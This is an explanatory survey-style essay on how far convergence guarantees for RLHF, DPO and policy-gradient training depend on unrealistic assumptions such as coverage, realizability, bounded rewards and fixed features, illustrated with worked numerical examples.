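# How far convergence guarantees for preference optimization rest on unrealistic assumptions

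## What does a convergence guarantee for preference optimization promise?

Preference optimization adjusts a language model after its initial training. People, or another model standing in for them, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then shifts the model towards answers like the ones marked better. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). A convergence guarantee for such a method is a theorem that training approaches some target as the data or the number of steps grows, if the loss, the reward or the network has certain properties. The theory is still young, and *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, calls current alignment methods empirically effective but theoretically fragile and lists the dynamics of preference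 optimization among the field's fundamental problems.

### From comparisons to a training loss

Theorists treat the language model as a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, which starts with a model already trained on good example answers. This model, called the reference policy π_ref, writes pairs of answers, and human labellers pick the one they prefer from each pair.

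The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into numbers. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. No finite difference gives 100%, so labellers who always agreed would imply an infinite difference. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt.

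To estimate the reward, one picks the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, this amounts to minimizing the average of ℓ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic loss. RLHF then looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from the policy, and β sets how strongly moving away from the reference is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

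This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, divides the objective by β and flips its sign, which leaves the average of log(π/(π_ref · e^(r/β))) to minimize. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, but dividing it by its sum over all answers, Z(x), makes it one. The quantity to minimize is then a KL divergence plus a term that does not involve π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is

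π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one with reward 1 and reference probability 0.01, the other with reward 0 and reference probability 0.99. The best policy raises the probability of the good answer only to about 0.027 at β = 1, but to 0.996 at β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward, r = β log(π⋆/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on reward differences within a prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π⋆ gives the DPO loss, the average of ℓ(u) over the recorded pairs, with

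u = β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The number u is the DPO margin. Training normally starts from the reference policy, so every margin starts at 0 and the loss starts at log 2, about 0.69. Each pair pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with weight β · σ(−u). This weight is β/2 at the start and approaches zero as the margin grows. Because u is a difference, the loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, which is called likelihood displacement.

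Some theorems concern another method, bilevel reward learning. It fits a reward while accounting for how training a policy on that reward changes the answers that are compared next.

### How much data, how many steps, and error in what?

Some guarantees bound the number of comparisons needed, and others bound the number of training steps. A theorem that bounds one usually assumes that the other is not a limitation.

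Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a statistical guarantee. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights estimated from n comparisons is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. The guarantee applies to the exact minimizer of the loss and does not cover how to compute it.

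An optimization guarantee, by contrast, bounds the error that remains after a finite number of training steps. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, object that much earlier theory assumed an oracle that returns the minimizer, and they study gradient descent itself. Their simplest theorem covers a policy with a separate parameter for each answer, rewards between 0 and 1, and pairs drawn uniformly from all possible answers. After T steps, the reward differences implied by the policy are within 0.588^T of the true ones, so fourteen steps bring the error below a thousandth. The theorem leaves out error from limited data because it uses the exact gradient, which in practice would take unlimited comparisons. A real training run has error from both its finite dataset and its finite number of steps.

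Theorems also differ in the quantity they bound, which may be the loss gap (how far the loss is above its minimum), the error in the reward, the quality of the policy measured by J or by average reward, or just the size of the gradient. People who train models care about the quality of the policy. The other quantities are easier to bound, but a small value of one of them does not guarantee a good policy.

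Zhu and colleagues show this for the error in the reward. Their measure of that error gives no weight to directions the comparisons don't cover. The measured error shrinks as data accumulate, yet they construct cases in which a policy that always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward stays at least 0.1 below the best possible average reward, however many comparisons there are. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example for DPO. Suppose there are three possible answers and the reference policy gives the third zero probability. A DPO policy can match the true rewards almost perfectly on the other two and still give the third a small positive probability. The KL penalty is then infinite, so J(π) = −∞.

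A bound on the gradient is weaker still, because the gradient can be small even when the policy is poor. For example, a policy might choose between two answers with rewards 1 and 0, picking the good one with probability σ(θ). The average reward is then σ(θ), and its slope is σ(θ)σ(−θ). At θ = −10, the slope is about 0.000045, but the policy picks the bad answer 99.995% of the time. This policy would satisfy a theorem that guarantees only a slope below 0.0001.

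### The conditions

The table gives each condition for a function f of one variable, where f_min is the lowest value of f, or the value f approaches if it never reaches a lowest value. With many parameters, the gradient replaces the slope f′, and the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, replaces f″. The limits on f″ then apply to each eigenvalue of the Hessian. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) gives general definitions for most of the conditions on f.

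| Condition | Formula | An example that meets it | An example that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convexity | f″(x) ≥ 0 | log(1 + e^(−x)) | sin x |
| Strong convexity | f″(x) ≥ μ, with μ > 0 | x², μ = 2 | log(1 + e^(−x)) |
| Smoothness | −L ≤ f″(x) ≤ L | x², L = 2 | x⁴ |
| Lipschitz continuity | −G ≤ f′(x) ≤ G | log(1 + e^(−x)), G = 1 | x² |
| Boundedness | −R ≤ f(x) ≤ R | sin x, R = 1 | x |
| Gradient domination (PL condition) | ½f′(x)² ≥ μ(f(x) − f_min), with μ > 0 | x² + 3 sin²x, μ = 1/32 | log(1 + e^(−x)) |
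| Realizability | the true function equals f_θ for some θ | truth 2x, models θx | truth x², models θx |
| Coverage | π(y) ≤ C · π_ref(y) for every y | coins with chances of heads 0.9 (π) and 0.3 (π_ref), C = 3 | an answer with π_ref(y) = 0 and π(y) > 0 |

The function log(1 + e^(−x)) appears so often because it is the logistic loss, which both reward fitting and DPO use. As a function of the margin, it is convex and smooth with L = 1/4, and its slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. It is not strongly convex, because it flattens out as the margin grows. For the same reason it satisfies gradient domination on any bounded interval but not on the whole line, as Garrigos and Gower point out.

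Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, however, and the margin depends on those in a complicated way. Even a toy network can lose the good properties. Let an input of 1 pass through two layers that each multiply by the same weight θ, so that u = θ². The loss becomes log(1 + e^(−θ²)), which is no longer convex. At θ = 0 the loss is at its maximum but its slope is zero, so training that starts there never moves. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, note that typical deep feed-forward networks have stationary points that are not optimal. Gradient domination over the whole parameter space rules out such points, because it requires the loss to be at its minimum wherever the gradient is zero.

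Realizability and coverage are assumptions about the model class and the data rather than the shape of the loss. Coverage comes in several strengths. Song and colleagues call it global when a single constant C works for every policy, and local when C need only work for policies within a set KL distance of the reference. Their analysis of DPO requires global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF with a bounded reward model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) remarks that one can hardly expect a dataset collected in advance to cover enough answers for state-of-the-art models.

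### What the conditions buy: gradient descent on a quadratic

Gradient descent repeats the update x ← x − ηf′(x), where η is the step size. For f(x) = x² the slope is 2x, so each step multiplies x by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1 the factor is 0.8, and ten steps starting from x = 1 bring x down to about 0.11. With η = 0.9 the factor is −0.8, so x jumps back and forth across the minimum but shrinks just as fast. With η = 1.1 the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps x is about 6.2 away from the minimum and the distance is still growing. The change from shrinking to growing happens at η = 1, which is 2/L.

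Smoothness gives the same safe range for functions that are not quadratic. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, derives it from the descent lemma, by which one step of gradient descent satisfies

f(x − ηf′(x)) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − ηL/2) · f′(x)²

For any η between 0 and 2/L, the loss therefore falls at every step until the slope is zero. At η = 1/L, it falls by at least f′(x)²/(2L) per step. If the loss has a lower limit f_min, these falls cannot add up to more than f(x₀) − f_min, so at least one of the first K steps starts from a point where the squared slope is at most 2L(f(x₀) − f_min)/K. Smoothness alone guarantees only that the slope becomes small at some step, and the point where it does may be a poor one, like θ = −10 in the example of the two answers.

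Gradient domination closes that gap. It makes f′(x)² at least 2μ times the loss gap, so a step of size 1/L multiplies the gap by at most 1 − μ/L, and after k steps

f(x_k) − f_min ≤ (1 − μ/L)^k · (f(x₀) − f_min)

This is geometric decrease, which optimization papers call linear convergence. Karimi and colleagues trace the result to work by Boris Polyak in 1963 and stress that the proof doesn't use convexity. Their example, x² + 3 sin²x, has negative curvature in places, but with L = 8 and μ = 1/32 every step still removes at least 1/256 of the remaining gap. Strong convexity implies gradient domination with the same μ, so it gives the same rate and also guarantees a unique minimum. Convexity and smoothness alone give a slower guarantee. Garrigos and Gower prove that the gap after k steps is then at most L(x₀ − x_min)²/(2k), where x_min is a minimizer.

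Adding a second variable shows why the ratio L/μ matters so much. The function 50x² + ½y² has curvature 100 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. The steep x direction requires a step size below 0.02. At η = 0.01, y shrinks by 1% per step and takes 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If the y term is removed, every point on the line x = 0 is a minimum, so strong convexity fails. Gradient domination still holds, with μ = 100, and one step of size 0.01 reaches a minimum. Large networks usually have many weight settings that fit the data equally well, so gradient domination is the more plausible of the two conditions for them.

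All of this assumes exact gradients, but in practice each step uses an estimate from a small batch of examples. Karimi and colleagues show that with a constant step size η, the expected gap shrinks geometrically, but only to a floor of LC²η/(4μ), where C² caps the average squared size of the estimated gradient. A smaller step lowers the floor but slows convergence. The cap on the gradient is also an assumption that needs checking.

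### How an assumption can be unrealistic

Some assumptions are clearly false for language models. The theorem of Shi and colleagues assumes a separate parameter (an adjustable number) for each possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments), there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens, and no network has that many parameters. Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features and train only the weights on top of them, though they acknowledge that the developers of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, could train the features as well. When an assumption is false, the theorem gives no information about whether training will fail, because the conditions in these theorems are sufficient but seldom necessary.

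Other assumptions hold only in a region around the starting point. The function x⁴ is smooth on any bounded interval but not on the whole line. With η = 0.1, gradient descent from x = 1 goes to 0.6, then 0.51, and on towards the minimum, but from x = 10 it jumps to −390 and then much farther away. For neural networks, Garrigos and Gower note that the training loss of a wide enough network satisfies gradient domination on bounded sets of weights but not everywhere. A theorem that relies on such a local condition also requires a proof, or an assumption, that training stays in the region. Karimi and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for logistic regression when the set of solutions is finite. Preference data can violate that condition. If a flexible model can rank every training pair correctly, it can always lower the logistic loss by widening the margins, so no finite solution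 exists.

An assumption can also hold with a constant so bad that the bound is useless. For margins between −5 and 5, the logistic loss satisfies gradient domination with L/μ of about 75. This ratio is roughly the number of steps that guarantees a 2.7-fold cut in the loss gap. It rises to about 11,000 for margins between −10 and 10, and to about 240 million for margins between −20 and 20.

The coverage assumption is a worse problem. Song and colleagues bound the shortfall of a DPO policy by a multiple of C√ε, where C is the coverage constant and ε is the average squared error of the policy's implied reward on answers from the reference policy. A language model gives every text some probability, so a finite C always exists. But if the reference policy gives each token of some 100-token answer a probability of 0.1, the whole answer has probability 10^(−100), and global coverage requires C to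 be at least 10^100. The bound is then below 1 only when ε is below about 10^(−200).

The difficulty remains even for policies near the reference. If the learned reward stays between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, Song and colleagues' bound on the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference is 20. By their calculation, a policy within that bound could give some answer a probability of 0.1 when that is e^200, or about 10^87, times the probability under the reference. They recognize this problem and address it in their local coverage condition by assuming that the constant is reasonably small.

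## How many comparisons are enough to learn a reward, and under what assumptions?

Zhu and colleagues proved the best-known theorem, which states that for linear rewards the error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The constant multiplying 1/√n matters just as much, because it grows exponentially with the reward differences between answers.

### From bounded rewards to an error bound

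The theorem assumes that r(x, y) = θ⋆ · φ(x, y), where φ is a vector of d known, fixed features of an answer and θ⋆ is the vector of their unknown weights. Both vectors have bounded length, so the rewards of two answers differ by at most some number R. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ minimizes the average logistic loss over all weight vectors within the length bound.

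For the i-th recorded pair, let x_i be the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. Weights θ imply a reward gap z_i = θ · x_i, and the second derivative of the loss in a direction v is the average over pairs of

σ(z_i) σ(−z_i) · (v · x_i)²

The factor σ(z)σ(−z) equals 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)). It shrinks as the gap grows, but since no gap exceeds R, it never falls below γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)). Bounded rewards therefore give the loss a minimum curvature in every direction in which the recorded pairs differ. (The lemma as printed has R/2 in the exponents, but its proof uses R.)

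Let Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆, and let E be the root-mean-square value of Δ · x_i, which is the typical error in the reward gap over the recorded pairs. Because the curvature is at least γ, the loss at θ̂ is at least the loss at θ⋆ plus g · Δ + γE²/2, where g is the gradient at θ⋆. Since θ̂ minimizes the loss, its loss is at most the loss at θ⋆, so γE²/2 ≤ −g · Δ.

The gradient at the true weights consists of label noise alone. Each pair contributes x_i times the difference between the predicted probability and the actual label, and this difference is zero on average. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the noise keeps the size of g · Δ below a constant times E · √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Dividing by E gives

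E ≤ (constant/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

An error of ε therefore takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²ε²) comparisons.

The same method covers rankings. InstructGPT's developers had labellers rank K answers, then split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate from these pairs converges, but that fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives an estimate with lower variance when there is a lot of data.

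### The price of large reward gaps

The table shows how γ depends on the largest gap. The last column gives the number of times labellers must compare a single pair of answers for the estimated gap to have a standard error of 0.5.

| Largest gap R | Chance that the worse answer wins | 1/γ | 1/γ² | Comparisons of one pair for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5.1 | 26 | 20 |
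| 2 | 12% | 9.5 | 91 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 150 | 23,000 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 490 million | 88,000 |

By the theorem's formula, a gap of 5 instead of 1 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 870, and a gap of 10 multiplies it by about 19 million. But the square in 1/γ² overstates the increase, because the proof allows the noise in every label to be as large as 1. A lopsided pair has very little noise, because the variance of its label is σ(z)σ(−z), the same small number as its curvature. Zhu and colleagues also derive the limiting distribution of the estimate for large n, and in that limit the number of comparisons needed grows only with 1/γ.

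That remaining exponential factor applies if labellers see only lopsided pairs. At a gap of 10, the worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and until it has won a few times it is hard to tell whether the gap is 10 or 12. Intermediate answers greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. In a chain of eleven answers, each better than the last by 1, comparing each neighbouring pair about 200 times gives the total gap of 10 with a standard error of 0.5. That takes about 2,000 comparisons, while comparing the two end answers directly would take about 88,000 for the same precision. So whether the number of comparisons must grow exponentially with the range of rewards depends on which pairs labellers see.

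The theorems don't establish which row of the table describes a language model, since they either leave R free or fix it for convenience. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) restricts features and weights to length 1, which caps the reward gap at 2. Other work puts all rewards between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that range is a substantive assumption, because the randomness of the labels fixes the scale of the reward. If R is 1, the worst possible answer beats the best one in 27% of comparisons, which can't be right when one answer is correct and the other is gibberish.

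Human error, though, roughly limits how large 1/γ can get. If labellers accidentally pick the wrong answer 1% of the time, no pair looks more lopsided than 99 to 1, which means a gap of 4.6 and a 1/γ of about 100. An AI judge that always returns the same verdict has no such limit, so γ is zero. A trained reward model's scores are an unreliable guide to R because training can keep widening the gaps between them.

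### Why a good reward estimate is not yet a good policy

The error E covers only the recorded pairs, while a policy can choose any answer. Suppose answer A has reward 1 and answers B and C have reward 0. Labellers compare A with B 10,000 times, but A with C only once. C wins that comparison with probability 27%. If it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate places C above A by as much as the length bound allows, and a greedy policy, which picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, picks C. The greedy policy's expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, however many times labellers compare A with B. The mistake barely raises E, because the pair A and C makes up about one ten-thousandth of the data.

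Zhu and colleagues analyse a pessimistic algorithm as a remedy. It considers all weight vectors that are statistically compatible with the data, scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any of them implies, and picks the policy with the highest score. In effect, it lowers each estimated reward by a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Since comparisons only reveal differences in reward, the algorithm measures rewards relative to a reference point. If that point is A in the example, A has no penalty and C's penalty is 100 times B's.

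The shortfall of the pessimistic policy is at most the error bound for E (plus a small regularization term) times a coverage number Λ, which measures how far the features of the best policy's answers extend in directions where the recorded pairs vary little. Only the best policy needs good coverage, because the penalty keeps the pessimistic policy away from bad answers with poor coverage.

Some coverage condition is unavoidable. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with more than six features and enough data, every method has a shortfall of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with coverage number Λ. Doubling Λ therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The lower bound has no factor of 1/γ, so it does not show that the exponential constant is necessary.

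Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, keep the linear reward and compare greedy and pessimistic policies. Their bound for the greedy policy is twice the error in the weights over all directions, including those the data don't cover. Their bound for the pessimistic policy uses only the error in covered directions, multiplied by √(dκ). Here κ measures how much the features differ between the target policy's answers and reference answers, relative to how much they differ between answers in the data, in the direction where this ratio is largest. They also relax the assumption of clean labels by letting an adversary overwrite a fraction of the labels and a privacy mechanism flip labels at random. The adversary does more damage when it acts after the privacy mechanism than before it.

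Developers can partly control coverage. Scheid and colleagues note that in practice labellers usually see two random answers from the initial model. Their method instead selects pairs before labelling so that the feature differences spread over as many directions as possible. Two excellent but very similar answers make a poor pair, because comparing them gives little information about any direction. Their guarantee matches a lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors, but the method can only select from answers the initial model has already written.

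Zhu and colleagues say that their algorithm for computing the pessimistic policy may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect.

### General rewards and exact minimization

Guarantees also exist for nonlinear reward models. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) allows any class of reward functions that contains the true one, an assumption called realizability. It also assumes that the link function, which turns a reward gap into a probability of preference, is known and has a slope of at least α over the possible gaps. For the Bradley-Terry model, α equals γ.

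They prove that both conditions on the link function matter. If the link function is unknown, a 73% preference might reflect a reward gap of 1 or 3, and the best policy can be impossible to identify even with two candidates. If its slope has no positive lower bound, as when labellers always choose the better answer, comparisons reveal only the order of the answers. Knowing that A beats B and B beats C doesn't show whether B is better than an even mixture of A and C, and a policy under a KL penalty has to make such trade-offs.

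Their bound uses the eluder dimension in place of the number of features. This is the length of the longest sequence of answers in which, for each new answer, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier answers but clearly disagree on the new one. It is roughly d for linear rewards but can be enormous for flexible classes. For example, if for every answer the class contains a function that gives a high reward to that answer alone, the eluder dimension is at least the number of possible answers. A larger class makes realizability easier to satisfy but can also raise the eluder dimension, and a large neural network satisfies realizability more easily than it keeps the eluder dimension small.

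The algorithm keeps the set of reward functions that fit the data so far. When the learner needs the reward of a new answer and all these functions roughly agree on it, the algorithm returns that value without asking labellers. Otherwise, labellers compare the answer many times with one fixed answer, and the algorithm converts the share of wins into a reward and discards the functions that no longer fit. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the eluder dimension and with 1/α². For a precision of 0.1 and gaps of at most 1, a single new answer takes about 2,600 repeated comparisons, before constants and a factor for the eluder dimension, which is not how labelling projects work. Checking for agreement is also computationally hard, because for neural networks it means finding the two networks that fit all the data and disagree most about the new answer.

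In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) aim for a method that developers can run. They first show why collecting new comparisons during training is not enough. Online DPO alternates between sampling answers from the current policy and refitting the DPO loss. In their example, there are only two answers and the reference policy rarely gives the better one. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy it produces stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

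The XPO algorithm adds one term to the DPO loss. The term rewards the policy for lowering the probability of answers sampled from the reference policy, which frees probability for untried answers. Under standard assumptions about how hard exploration is, XPO provably finds a near-optimal policy whether or not the initial model has good coverage. In a small experiment, it matched other variants of DPO with significantly less preference data.

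However, the version of XPO in the theorem relies on an oracle that finds the exact minimizer of the loss over the whole policy class in every round. For linear rewards this is harmless, because the logistic loss is convex and gradient descent can get close to the minimum. The proof of Zhu and colleagues also tolerates an approximate minimizer, though this adds an extra term. For a neural network, the loss is not convex in the weights, and these proofs don't show that training finds the minimum or comes near it.

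When reward gaps are large, a model can have large errors in its estimates of them even if its expected loss is close to the minimum. If every recorded pair has a true gap of 5, a model that puts every gap at 7 has an expected loss only 0.008 above the minimum. The error bound divides by γ to account for this insensitivity of the loss.

### What work from 2025 and 2026 removed, and what it kept

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses neither pessimism nor its counterpart in online learning, optimism, which adds a bonus for uncertain answers. Its algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the policy that is optimal for that estimate. This greedy approach can work here, although it failed in the example with answers A, B and C, because the objective, unlike the one in that example, keeps the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and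 1, the optimal policy then gives each answer between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability, so one lucky comparison cannot move all the probability to an answer that the reference policy rarely gives.

The penalty also slows the growth in the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε, from 1/ε² to 1/ε. But the bound contains the factor (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1 and about 79 billion at β = 0.1. Assuming rewards between 0 and 1 limits the exponential growth caused by large reward gaps, but the bound still grows exponentially in 1/β. In simulations with β = 1, six possible answers and a handful of features, Wu and colleagues find that greedy sampling does almost as well as optimism, with slightly higher accumulated loss. They do not test the small values of β at which the bound is too large to be useful.

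The same paper proves a version without the Bradley-Terry model, in which preferences may be circular. The target is then the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each trained to produce the answers that labellers prefer. The factor corresponding to 120 is about 95,000 at β = 1 and about 10^39 at β = 0.1. Both versions assume realizability, exact maximum likelihood and, for data collected in advance, coverage of the reference policy's answers.

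Adding exploration bonuses during training can remove a guarantee's dependence on how well the original dataset covers the possible answers. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) shows this for training that must also keep the average harmfulness of answers below a threshold. The result still assumes Bradley-Terry labels and bounded rewards.

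In January 2026, Li, Yi and colleagues took a different approach in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They criticize earlier theory for assuming coverage that high-dimensional data rarely provide and for treating policy training as an exact maximization. They analyze gradient ascent on the KL-penalized objective using algorithmic stability. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training prompt barely changes the trained policy's objective value on any prompt, and a stable algorithm does about as well on new prompts as on the training prompts.

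The analysis assumes the true reward is known, so n counts prompts and the theorem does not address how many human comparisons are needed. The reward is linear in fixed, bounded features φ, and the policy has the matching form π_θ ∝ π_ref · exp(θ · φ). The gradient is then V(θ)(θ⋆ − θ), where V(θ) is the covariance of the features of the policy's answers, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient is zero only when θ and θ⋆ differ, if at all, in directions where the features do not vary across answers to those prompts. These differences do not affect the training objective, so every stationary point is optimal for it.

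To extend this to new prompts, Li and colleagues need a coverage condition, though a weaker one than in earlier work. Every feature vector must lie in the span of the directions in which features vary on the training prompts, up to a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The shortfall of a stationary point is then of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. They describe this bound as independent of the dimension, which is true of the rate but hardly of the constant, because the constant contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of V. If the features have length at most C and vary in k directions, this eigenvalue is at most C²/k, so the bound still grows at least like √(k/n).

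Li and colleagues also assume that the answers to a prompt have linearly independent features. A prompt can then have no more answers than there are features, but a language model can produce vastly more. The number of training steps is another obstacle. To match the 1/√n rate, gradient ascent needs about n² steps, and its stochastic version, which uses one prompt at a time, needs about n⁴. For 10,000 prompts, that is about 10^8 and 10^16 steps. Other work studies the convergence of the policy step under different assumptions.

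### Training the whole network

All these versions of the linear guarantees assume fixed features. Developers who freeze a network and fit only a new last layer come close to this setting, although the true reward must still be linear in the frozen features. Training the whole network breaks several of the setting's assumptions.

The noise argument works because the features are fixed before the labels are collected, so label noise averages to zero for each feature difference. The argument fails when the features are trained on the same labels, because they then depend on the noise. Training the features on half of the data and fitting the last layer on the other half would fix this step, but it would not justify the assumption that the reward is linear in the learned features.

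The number of comparisons needed also depends on the dimension d. For a last layer with 4,096 features and the milder 1/γ scaling, a root-mean-square error of 1 in the reward gaps requires about 21,000 comparisons if R is 1, and about 600,000 if R is 5. Scheid and colleagues say datasets usually contain between 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons, so with frozen features the theory gives numbers of roughly the right size. If d counts all the weights of a network with 7 billion parameters, the same formula gives at least 36 billion comparisons.

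A bound based on the number of weights, d, may greatly overestimate how many comparisons are needed. When the estimate includes a regularization term, the proof can replace d with the number of directions in which the recorded pairs vary appreciably. Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to lie near a low-dimensional surface, which would make this number much smaller than d. Anyone with a reward model and its training pairs could compute it.

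Curvature in the reward itself is harder to handle. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues treat rewards that are not linear in the weights but have bounded values, gradients and second derivatives. With unlimited data, the true weights still minimize the loss. But the bound on the squared error includes a term proportional to α₂/γ, where α₂ caps the reward's second derivative, and this term doesn't shrink with more comparisons. They leave open how to prove that the error vanishes. The term is small only if the reward is almost linear in the weights over the whole region the theorem allows. This is plausible near the starting weights, where the reward is approximately linear and its gradients at the starting point serve as the fixed features. How far training can move the weights before this approximation fails depends on how smooth the network is.

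## Does the reinforcement learning step of RLHF provably converge?

The reinforcement learning step provably converges for a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every answer, if the reward is fixed and training uses exact gradients. However, the number of steps can be enormous because the gradient almost vanishes when the policy rarely gives good answers. Theorems about PPO and GRPO, two algorithms widely used for language models, mostly either guarantee only that the gradient becomes small or assume that it stays large away from the optimum.

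### The policy gradient

Take one prompt and a reward that no longer changes. A tabular softmax policy gives answer a the probability π(a) = e^(θ_a)/Σ_b e^(θ_b), where θ_a is the answer's logit. A language model applies the same formula to each token, with a network computing the logits. In both cases the gradient of the average reward is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of

∇log π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄)

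where r̄ is the policy's current average reward on the prompt. Training therefore makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. For a tabular policy, the gradient with respect to one logit is π(a)(r(a) − r̄).

When a policy chooses between two answers whose rewards differ by Δ, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the better answer's logit is π(1 − π)Δ, where π is that answer's probability. If π is one in a million, the gradient is about 0.000001Δ. The average reward is an S-shaped function of the gap between the two logits. Its slope rises and then falls, whereas a concave function's slope never rises, so theorems about concave maximization do not apply.

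With a KL penalty, the gradient becomes π(1 − π)(Δ − βg), where g is the increase in the good answer's log-odds since training began. At the start g is zero, so the penalty has no effect and the flat stretch remains.

### Convergence in the limit, and at what rate

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) that exact gradient ascent on a tabular softmax policy reaches the best possible reward in the limit. Their theorem covers problems with many successive decisions, but it requires a small step size and a positive chance of starting in every state, and it gives no convergence rate. The proof is delicate because the best policy is usually deterministic, which requires infinite logits, and because the gradient vanishes near every bad deterministic policy.

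Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied a rate. For one prompt with a single best answer a⋆, they show that

size of the gradient ≥ π(a⋆) · (best reward − average reward)

This is a weaker form of gradient domination, in which the probability of the best answer replaces a constant. They also show that no constant would work. If three answers have rewards 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities 2ε, ½ − 2ε and ½, then for small ε the shortfall in expected reward exceeds ½, but the gradient's norm is at most 3ε.

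With rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the shortfall after t steps is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best answer has had so far. c can be lower than the best answer's starting probability. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and the probabilities are 2%, 70% and 28%. An exact gradient step then makes the best answer less probable, because the second-best answer gains faster. Mei and colleagues prove that c never falls to zero but have no general formula for it. If training starts from equal probabilities for K answers, c is 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t. A length limit makes K finite, as the theorem requires, but the bound is useless when there are 10^470 possible answers.

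The bound also overstates the number of steps needed. In the two-answer case with Δ = 1 and a starting probability of one in a million, it guarantees a shortfall of 0.1 only after 5 × 10^13 steps, while direct calculation gives about 1.25 million. The table shows how many exact gradient steps of size 0.4 it takes to raise the good answer's probability to 50%. Supervised training maximizes the good answer's log-probability, and natural policy gradient is a rescaled method described below.

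| Starting probability | Policy gradient | Supervised training | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 18 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | about 140 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 12,500 | 13 | 24 |
| 1 in a million | about 1,250,000 | 19 | 35 |

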